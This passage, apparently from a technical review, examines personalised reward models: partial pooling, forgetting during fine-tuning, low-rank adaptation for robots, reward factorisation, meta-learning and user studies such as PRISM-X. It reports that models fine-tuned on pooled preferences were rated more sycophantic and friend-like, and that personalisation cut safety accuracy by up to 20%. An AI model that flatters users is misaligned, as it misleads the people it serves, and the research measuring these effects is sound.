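| Entertainment | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| Literature and art | 80.1% | 84.9% |
| Average | 77.9% | 83.1% |

General training improved accuracy in every field, by 5.2 points on average. For Alpaca, the average gain was 2.4 points.

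A simpler explanation for this gain than partial pooling is that the models without the general stage had less training. Every stage was a single pass at a low learning rate, so those models saw only about a third as many comparisons in total. A few more passes over the field's own data might have closed some of the gap. The amount of training can't fully explain the gain, though, because adding two more datasets to the general stage slightly lowered the average, to 82.2%. Partial pooling doesn't explain the gain well because, with about 49,000 training comparisons per field, random noise should have averaged out almost completely, leaving the pool little to correct.

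The four fields are also a poor stand-in for individuals. A poet's answer has a recognisable style whatever the question, so the model can learn to identify the author. Real people choose between answers that differ in less obvious ways, and they sometimes change their minds.

### What the model forgets

Cheng and colleagues' models became less accurate on general comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness as they learned the preferences of one field. The decline occurred in all four fields and was faster for Alpaca than for LLaMA, but two remedies reduced it.

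Cheng and colleagues broadened the general training stage by adding 19,600 comparisons from WebGPT and comparisons derived from GPT-4's ratings of answers to 52,000 instructions. The models then kept more of their general accuracy, but their accuracy on the customised preferences fell by 0.9 points.

The other was to add an imitation loss to the customised stage, so that the network also learns to predict the text of the preferred response:

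$$L = L_{\text{ranking}} + \mu\,L_{\text{imitation}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the weight on imitation, not the population average. A weight of 1 protected general accuracy but made the model noticeably worse at predicting the field's own preferences. A weight of 0.1 still protected general accuracy well and reduced average accuracy in the four fields by less than 0.2 points. Predicting text presumably keeps the network's internal states closer to those the general scores depend on.

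Forgetting can affect safety as well. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users, and tested it on RewardBench. Personalising on Reddit summaries changed little, but personalising on two sets of simulated users lowered performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%. In one of these sets, P-SOUPS, the users differ only in the expertise, amount of information and style they want, so learning a preference such as a friendly tone can make a model worse at recognising unsafe answers.

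In robotics, forgetting can make a robot fail at its basic task. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) took reward models for tasks such as closing a drawer and fine-tuned them on a few dozen to a few hundred comparisons that expressed a preferred style. In one example, the user wants the drawer closed from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning on 200 comparisons, the reward model gave high scores to only a narrow range of situations, and a robot trained with it might push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer.

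Their remedy is low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights $W_0$ and learns a small correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, $W_0$ has 65,536 weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ is a 256 × 16 matrix and $A$ is a 16 × 256 matrix, so there are 8,192 weights to train, an eighth as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same scores as the original. The low rank works somewhat like stopping training early, because it limits how much a few comparisons can change the model.

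Marta and colleagues compared four methods on six simulated tasks, with two amounts of feedback for each task. Ordinary fine-tuning scored lowest on the original task in 11 of the 12 settings. Low-rank adaptation beat it on the original task in all 12 settings and on the new style in eight. Three of the four settings where low-rank adaptation did not beat it on the new style used the smaller amount of feedback, so the low-rank restriction may sometimes slow learning of the new style.

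They also trained a four-legged robot to follow a person while staying on one side. The robot completed the basic task in 65% of 20 trials after low-rank adaptation, compared with 10% after ordinary fine-tuning. Another method, which creates extra training data from the existing comparisons, reached 75%, but the robot nearly collided with something in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for low-rank adaptation.

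A program supplied the preferences in these experiments, and the starting model had learned a task rather than a group's preferences. The results are therefore good evidence about forgetting, but they don't show whether training on other people's preferences helps predict one person's.

### Sharing features instead of scores

People can disagree about which response is better and still care about the same features. Other people's data can then help a reward model recognise those features, while one person's comparisons determine how much each feature counts for her.

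Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) tried this in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* with a small wheeled robot that finds lost items. The robot uses videos on a screen, sounds and head movements to signal what it is doing. Twenty-five people browsed up to a hundred signals at a time and played the ones that interested them on the robot. A feature network trained on these choices learned to place the signals a person had tried near each other and away from those they had ignored.

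Then 42 new people each ranked ten sets of five signals of one kind. The researchers froze the feature network and trained a small reward model for each person on 70% of that person's data. For comparison, they also trained a whole network from raw signals, using only that person's rankings. The table gives accuracy on held-out data, which the researchers call test preference accuracy. The shared features come from the version that also learned to reconstruct the signals.

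| Kind of signal | One person's rankings alone | Shared features plus one person's rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 0.938 | 0.973 |
| Sounds | 0.902 | 0.940 |
| Head movements | 0.569 | 0.971 |

For head movements, the large improvement over training from scratch came from freezing most of the network's weights, not from other people's data. Features from a frozen network with random weights did about as well as the shared features. The network trained from scratch failed because it had too many adjustable weights for so few rankings. For videos and sounds, the shared features beat random ones and improved on training from scratch by nearly four points.

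Accuracies of 97% are also surprisingly high for human choices. Dennler and colleagues don't say whether they split each person's data by whole rankings or by pairs. Splitting by pairs could inflate the accuracies, as in the lookup-table example in the first section. Two of the ten sets also reused signals that the person had ranked highest in earlier sets.

### Sharing within groups

When a population splits into groups with different tastes, the overall average may suit nobody. A developer can instead pool data among people who make similar choices. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated walking and running robots in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. They also argue that grouping is practical, because the maker of a medical exoskeleton has to validate every version of its software, and validating three versions is easier than validating one per user.

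Their 30 users were scripts that gave different weights to three qualities, such as posture, energy use and regularity of gait. Each user labelled single clips as good or bad, which is a simpler form of feedback than a comparison. The method has five steps:

1. Set the labels aside and train an encoder on everyone's clips to predict how the robot's state changes after each action. Then freeze the encoder.
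2. Give each group its own decoder, a small network that turns the encoder's output into a score.
3. Assign each user to the group whose decoder best explains that user's labels.
4. Retrain each decoder, counting labels from its own group fully and labels from everyone else at a weight of 0.05.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, then train one robot controller per group.

The small weight in step 4 acts as partial pooling, so outsiders' labels have more influence in smaller groups. With 50 labels per user and three groups of ten, each group has 500 labels of its own, and outsiders' labels count as another 50. If a group shrinks to one user, it has 50 labels of its own, and outsiders' labels count as 72.5.

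Kim and colleagues measured how well each user liked the resulting behaviour, according to that user's own script. For a hopping robot, they varied the number of labels per user:

- With 10 to 50 labels each, training by group clearly beat both a single pooled model and separate individual models overall.
- With 500 labels each, individual models gave the highest average satisfaction.
- The pooled model served the worst-off 30% of users well when labels were scarce, but its results for them fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels.

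The first two results follow the pattern in the partial-pooling table, with sharing most useful when each person has supplied little data.

In this task, the shared encoder mattered more than the small weight on outsiders' labels. Average satisfaction was 0.766 with both, 0.747 without the outsiders' labels and 0.643 without the shared encoder. The differences were much smaller on a running robot, with scores between 0.784 and 0.798. Kim and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning a pooled model on one user, so we can't tell whether using groups would beat individual fine-tuning.

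### A test with the people who gave the data

Apart from the people who ranked robot signals, the individuals in these experiments were mostly programs or language models. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 human participants from the PRISM dataset back after two years to try models trained on their own earlier judgements.

Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the second was the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences. The third was a personalised version that also learned ten vectors for each user and added them to the start of that user's prompt. The fourth had a written description of the user in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues trained the language models directly on the preferences, with no separate reward model.

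| Model | Chosen as best opening response | Rating after the conversation, compared with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuned with user vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Pooled training accounted for three-quarters of the personalised model's gain in rating. The remaining difference, about 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, was statistically significant, but the difference in opening choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the two fine-tuned models did not differ significantly.

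The extra gain could be small partly because PRISM has only about 41 comparisons per user. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that people may return to the same topics, so a pooled model that has learned what people want on each topic is already partly personalised. However, the raw comparison may understate the benefit of personal data. Both fine-tuned models wrote longer responses, which participants liked. After an adjustment for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the ordinary model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

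The experiment suggests that most of what a language model can learn from this dataset is common to many people. But it doesn't strictly test fine-tuning on one person, because the user vectors and the rest of the model were trained together, and it doesn't include a model trained on one person's data alone.

Some of those common preferences may be bad for the people who hold them. A language model graded the conversations on a ten-point scale and rated the two fine-tuned models 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with these traits. Fine-tuning on one person wouldn't necessarily remove a preference for flattery that she shares with everyone else.

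Kirk and colleagues also repeated the study with GPT-4o playing each participant. Given the same conversations, it picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, the reverse of the order among real participants. Simulated users therefore provide weak evidence about personalisation when its effect is small.

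### How much there is to gain

The benefit of personal data depends on how much people disagree and how consistently each person chooses. Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% differ from the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 5 annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
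| PersonalLLM, 8 simulated users | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| P-SOUPS, 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |

Across the three datasets, a reward model that learned shared and individual preferences together was the most accurate, beating separate individual models by up to 6%. The largest gains were on P-SOUPS, whose creators deliberately gave the users opposing preferences. On the Reddit summaries, the only dataset of the three with human judgements, pooled, individual and jointly trained models were about equally accurate.

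Experiments with simulated users tend to favour training on one person's data. The researcher can make simulated users disagree as much as desired, and more disagreement makes the average less useful. Simulated users also never contradict themselves, so each user's own data is more informative. In the partial-pooling calculation, this means more variance between people and less noise.

Personalisation has less room to improve accuracy for real people. If the Reddit annotators would repeat their own choices 90% of the time, the best possible accuracy for any one of them would be between 90% and 95%, by the reasoning used for labeller agreement in the first section. The majority's choice already matches theirs 81% to 87% of the time, so perfect personalisation could be 3 to 14 points more accurate than perfectly predicting the majority.

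Before training any personalised models, a developer can estimate how much fine-tuning on one person could improve predictions of her choices. A few dozen people would judge the same pairs, and each would judge some of them again a week later. If the majority choice among the others predicts a person's choices almost as well as her own earlier answers do, fine-tuning on her comparisons can improve the predictions only a little.

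## How many people, and how many comparisons from each, does personalisation need?

A data collection budget for personalised reward models has to cover people as well as inputs. Comparisons from many people show how preferences vary, while many comparisons from one person show what that person prefers. Choosing between them is like choosing between new inputs and more comparisons on old ones, except that one comparison per person is never enough.

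In the earlier example, 58% of a population chose answer A, either because people were divided or because everyone was nearly indifferent. Asking each person for a second comparison, on a pair that poses the same choice, can show which explanation is right. If people are divided and pick their own group's favourite with probability 0.9, a person makes the same choice twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If everyone is nearly indifferent, the probability is 0.58² + 0.42² = 0.51. Two comparisons each from thirty people would usually be enough to distinguish these cases, which is impossible with one comparison per person, even from a million people.

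The number of people matters because some tastes are rare. A random sample of 20 people has a 67% chance of missing a taste that 2% of the population shares, and a sample of 200 has a 2% chance.

How many comparisons each person must supply depends on how complicated tastes are. The partial-pooling calculation in the previous section estimated one number per person. Suppose instead that taste has $J$ independent parts of equal importance, and that each comparison carries some information about all of them. With the same noise, the best mixture of personal and pooled data leaves this share of the variation between people unexplained after $m$ comparisons:

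$$\frac{10J}{m + 10J}$$

| Parts of taste | 5 comparisons | 15 comparisons | 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 40% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 57% | 29% |
| 6 | 92% | 80% | 55% |
| 50 | 99% | 97% | 91% |

Doubling the number of features used to describe a person doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same result. Personalisation from a dozen answers can therefore work well only if a few features describe most of the differences between people, or if the developer picks very informative questions.

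### Reward factorisation

The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, called PReF, assumes that people care about the same features but weight them differently. Person $i$'s score for response $y$ to input $x$ is

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

where $\phi_j$ is a feature that everyone shares and $\lambda_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives it. If answer A is one unit briefer than B and B is one unit more cautious, someone with weights of 2 on brevity and 1 on caution prefers A by a gap of 1. Someone with the opposite weights prefers B by the same gap.

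The researchers fit the model as follows:

1. Collect comparisons with a record of who made each one, and arrange them in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses.
2. Approximate the table with a small number of patterns, using singular value decomposition. This gives starting values for the weights and features.
3. Train a network to compute the features from text, adjusting features and weights together to fit the comparisons. A penalty keeps the weights small.
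4. For a new person, freeze the features and fit only the weights.
5. After each answer, ask next about the pair whose score gap the answers so far leave most uncertain.

On simulated users, choosing the questions this way took 15 answers to reach the performance that random questions reached with more than 40. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to reach the same performance.

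The first step conflicts with the advice to spread comparisons over many inputs, because the table is useful only if several people judge the same pairs. With 6,000 comparisons, a developer could collect one judgement on each of 6,000 pairs, or judgements from 50 people on each of 120 pairs. PRISM's users wrote their own prompts, so they didn't judge the same pairs. The researchers therefore added simulated judgements until each prompt had 50.

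They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, with features learned from 84 simulated users. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The researchers fitted each volunteer's weights to their first 15 choices. The other 15 comparisons paired an answer from GPT-4o with a version of it personalised using those weights. Volunteers chose the personalised version 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

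There were 420 test choices, but the interval is as wide as about 92 independent choices would give. If the interval accounts for the similarity between choices made by the same volunteer, the correlation between those choices is about 0.25. At that correlation, 28 volunteers could never provide the equivalent of more than about 110 independent choices, however many each made. Narrowing the interval much would therefore require more volunteers.

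The test also didn't include a version built on average weights or on another volunteer's weights. In PRISM-X, most of the improvement came from preferences that people shared, and some of the 67% could have come from shared preferences too.

### Meta reward modelling

PReF's penalty pulls a new person's weights towards zero, so PReF can't predict that person's preferences before their first answer. *One Adapts to Any* uses the same weighted sum but learns its starting weights by meta-learning across people, as Hejna and Sadigh did across robot tasks.

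During training, the model adapts its weights to each person with one small step on a tenth of that person's comparisons. It then adjusts both the starting weights and the shared features to reduce the adapted weights' error on the other nine-tenths. People whose choices the adapted model predicts badly count for more in this adjustment. Using more than two features brought no noticeable gain.

The experiments used 1,287 PRISM users, with an average of six conversations each, and 40 annotators of Reddit summaries. Half the people in each dataset were used for training, and the other half were treated as new. Each Reddit annotator in the training half supplied either 100 or 150 comparisons, and each new annotator supplied 50. Each new PRISM user supplied half of their data. The table shows accuracy on the new people's remaining comparisons, averaged over 20 random splits.

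| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per training person | Reddit, 150 per training person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, used unchanged | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Pooled model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Meta reward modelling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |

All three rows use the same underlying network. Pooled training added about five points, and personalisation added another 0.7 to 1.3. A variant that fitted each person's weights without the learned starting point reached only 63.1% on PRISM, which is worse than a model that ignores who the person is.

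Accuracy rose steadily for every method tested as new people supplied more comparisons. Meta reward modelling, which fits personal weights from a learned starting point, was the most accurate throughout, and its lead was clearest when people had supplied very few comparisons. *LoRe*, which fits personal weights without that starting point, improved noticeably only when people supplied more.

For the tenth of new PRISM users with the least accurate predictions, accuracy was 37.9%, well below guessing. Part of this is luck, because even if every user had a true accuracy of 65% and 20 independent test comparisons, the lowest tenth would average about 46%.

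### What a few more comparisons add

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read some of a person's past comparisons, write a description of their tastes and a weighted list of criteria, and score new responses against the list. They varied how many past comparisons it read for 131 real users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers.

| Past comparisons | Accuracy | Standard error |
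|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.78% | 2.66 |
| 2 | 64.62% | 2.07 |
| 3 | 72.68% | 1.85 |
| 4 | 72.50% | 1.64 |
| *Pooled model, none* | *67.21%* | *2.07* |

With one comparison from each person, the personalised model did clearly worse than the pooled one. With two it was behind by less than the margin of error, and with three it was ahead by 5.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues argue that three choices are the fewest that can show a consistent pattern. But three choices can't identify a person's preferences precisely. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FSPO* that $N$ two-way choices can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of person, so three choices can distinguish at most eight. The partial-pooling formula also predicts gradual improvement, with no sudden jump at the third comparison. The levelling off therefore probably reflects how this model uses its examples, and a different model might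 keep improving.

The advantage over pooling may also be smaller for ordinary users, because the benchmark includes only users who seemed well suited to personalisation. The advantage fell to 2.3 points when the network had 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* identifies one reason why extra examples may not help. It tested reward models with a user's past comparisons in the prompt, then swapped the labels in that history so that every rejected response became the preferred one. Although the swapped history describes someone with opposite tastes, only 14% of the models' initially correct predictions changed. The models did use the examples in some way. On one dataset, including them raised a model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but its test accuracy was only 53%, which is severe overfitting.

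The researchers' remedy, a form of test-time training, writes each past comparison directly into one of the network's weight matrices:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,v\,(k^{+} - k^{-})^{\top}$$

Here $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the network's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected responses, $v$ is a direction associated with high reward, and $\eta$ is the step size. A new response then scores higher if its vector resembles those of past choices, and lower if it resembles those of past rejections. With this update, swapping the labels changed 78% of the correct predictions. The swap is an easy check to run on any personalised model, and it would show whether P-GenRM's fourth comparison added nothing or the model failed to use it.

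### Longer histories in image generation

The best evidence on people with more comparisons comes from choices between images. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, a site where people write prompts and choose between generated images. They set aside 50 comparisons from each user for testing and trained on the rest.

Their reward model has 50 shared features, and each user's weights are the sum of a population average and a personal deviation:

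$$\lambda_u = G + b_u$$

A penalty on $b_u$ keeps users with little data close to the average, which is partial pooling. For the 120 users with 31 to 60 training comparisons, accuracy was 77.1% with personal weights and 69.3% with shared weights. Personal weights improved accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 points in each of the four groups of users, from the 66 with 11 to 20 comparisons to the 390 with more than 60.

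If all 50 features were equally important, at least 90% of the variation would remain unexplained after 50 comparisons, by the formula at the start of this section. The gains suggest that a few of the features account for most of the differences in taste.

However, the four groups contain different people, so comparing them doesn't show how accuracy changes as one person supplies more comparisons. People who made hundreds of choices may have more settled tastes than people who made 60. To measure the effect of more data, Bai and colleagues could have trained on 10, 20, 40 and then 60 comparisons from each of the 390 users who supplied the most.

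All 631 users also contributed to training the shared features, so none was new to the model. The random split probably put comparisons of images for the same prompt in both the training and test data, so some of the gain may come from learning what a user wanted from a particular prompt.

### Many people with eight comparisons each

When each person supplies few comparisons, a developer can look for other people who made similar choices. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adapted this idea from shopping and film recommendations. Its experiments simulated 10,000 users who each judged about 8 or 16 pairs from a pool of 25,993.

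Two users with eight random pairs each have only a 0.25% chance of sharing one. But with 10,000 users, each has about 25 others who judged one of the same pairs, and those users are linked to still others. CoPL uses these links in five steps:

1. Draw a network that connects each user to the responses they judged, with separate kinds of link for preferred and rejected responses.
2. Give every user and response a vector of numbers, and repeatedly update each vector using those it is linked to.
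3. Train the updates so that the match between a user's vector and a response's vector predicts the user's choices.
4. Train a language model to score new text, using the user's vector to select one of eight small sets of extra weights. Everyone also shares a ninth set.
5. For a new user, average the vectors of existing users who preferred some of the same responses, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices best match the new user's answers.

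The fifth step requires no further training. With four kinds of simulated user and 16 comparisons from each new user, accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 55.7% for a pooled model. With two kinds of user and eight comparisons from each new user, accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 62.8% for a pooled model.

In the two-kind version, the network of links predicted existing users' choices between familiar responses with 85% accuracy, but the language model reached only about 64% on new text. Even a model that knew each user's group and had all the labels reached only 64.5%. The main obstacle was judging unfamiliar responses, so more comparisons per user would have helped little.

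### Simulated people and real people

Eight comparisons were enough in Choi and colleagues' experiment with two kinds of user because the two groups disagree on about half of the pairs. The chance that eight random pairs include none on which they disagree is about 0.4%. The simulated users are consistent and, unlike real people, come in only two kinds, so a single pair on which the groups disagree shows which group a new user belongs to.

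The next table compares personalised models with pooled models on simulated and real people.

| Data | People | Pooled | Personalised | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, *Using Context Is Not Enough* | Simulated, two kinds | 49.9% | 74.5% | 24.6 |
| UF-P-4, same source | Simulated, four kinds | 58.5% | 64.6% | 6.1 |
| PersonalLLM, same source | Simulated, many kinds | 50.0% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
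| PRISM, *One Adapts to Any* | Real | 64.2% | 64.9% | 0.7 |
| Reddit summaries, same source | Real | 67.8% | 69.0% | 1.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues | Real, filtered | 67.2% | 72.7% | 5.5 |
| Pick-a-Pic, Bai and colleagues | Real, 31–60 comparisons | 69.3% | 77.1% | 7.8 |

The sources use different methods and networks, but meta reward modelling was tested on both UF-P-2 and PRISM. It beat the pooled model by almost 21 points on UF-P-2 and by 0.7 points on PRISM.

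Much of the difference comes from the choice of test pairs. Choi and colleagues used a version of UF-P-2 that includes both pairs on which the two groups agree and pairs on which they disagree. Their pooled model scored 74.5% where the groups agreed and 49.9% where they disagreed. A pooled score near 50% on a whole test therefore suggests that the groups disagree on almost every pair in it. Such a test is useful for comparing personalisation methods, but it greatly exaggerates how much a typical user would gain.

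For real people, the gains are larger for images and for data filtered for personalisation. People's tastes may differ more in pictures than in summaries. The Pick-a-Pic figure is also the only one of the four measured on people who had helped train the shared features.

Simulated data can still help to train models for real people. Singh and colleagues generated more than a million simulated preferences and trained a language model to adapt to a few choices from each user. Its answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time with simulated users and 70% with real ones. They found that the simulated users had to be varied and consistent. To get variety, they asked a model for several viewpoints on a question before it wrote the responses. For consistency, they refined any user description that was too vague until it implied a clear choice. This makes training easier, but it removes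 the hesitation that makes real people hard to predict.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions that people had asked online, along with lists of what each person wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met those wants and one that avoided them. Raters gave both kinds high marks for general quality, though the answers that avoided what the person wanted scored somewhat lower.

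No reward model exceeded 75.94% in any of the three subject areas, and five models fine-tuned for personalisation or on pooled preferences scored between 49% and 68%. Most of these tests gave the model no information about the user, so accuracies above 50% must come from things that many people want, or from the remaining difference in quality. Adding the user's past questions directly to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level.

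The benchmark has only one question per person, so it can't show how many comparisons personalisation needs. But it raises a problem for every method in this section, because what someone wants from an answer may depend more on the question than on any lasting taste.

### Does one person's data cover enough inputs?

One person's comparisons form a small dataset, and its inputs can be as repetitive as those of any other dataset. In *One Adapts to Any*, new PRISM users had an average of three conversations each for adaptation. Even if those contain 20 comparisons, they may cover only three subjects. If all three conversations are about cooking, a model could learn that the user likes short answers in general, though the evidence covers only cooking.

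In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for music recommendations, and the history given to the model already contains comparisons of music recommendations. When the same user asks about moral responsibility, the model produces a noticeably different list of criteria. Accurate predictions about music after three comparisons are therefore weak evidence of how well three comparisons on music would predict choices on philosophy.

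As the first section noted, a test on new users who write their own prompts changes the people and the inputs together. PReF's division of people and prompts separates the two, but it needs real annotators. A suitable experiment could work like this:

1. Choose 200 training prompts on ten subjects and 100 new prompts on five other subjects. Fix two responses to each, so that everyone judges the same pairs.
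2. Before training, assign people at random to a training group and a group of new people.
3. Have everyone judge 40 training prompts for fitting, another 20 training prompts for testing, and 20 new prompts for testing.
4. Train the shared features on the training group's fitting comparisons. Then fit each new person's weights to 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 of that person's fitting comparisons.
5. Measure accuracy separately for each combination of people and prompts.

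| | Training prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training group | Familiar people, familiar inputs | Familiar people, new inputs |
| New people | New people, familiar inputs | New people, new inputs |

A drop from the top row to the bottom row measures the effect of new people, and a drop from left to right measures the effect of new inputs. If the model does as well for new people as for the training group on training prompts, but much worse for new people on new prompts, then what it learned about their tastes does not carry over to other subjects.

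To help explain the results, the researchers could fit some new people's weights to 20 comparisons on two subjects and others' to 20 comparisons across all ten. This would directly test how much the range of subjects in a person's data matters. They could also test how well the average weights and a randomly chosen stranger's weights predict each person's choices. If a stranger's weights predict those choices almost as well as the person's own, the model has learned little about that person.

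The experiment would have to be large. If the personalised and average models disagree on 10% of pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.10/N}$ with $N$ independent test comparisons. Each combination would therefore need about 9,000 test comparisons, or 20 from each of 450 people, for a gain of one point, typical of the results on PRISM and Reddit, to be three standard errors from zero. Correlation among one person's choices would raise that number.
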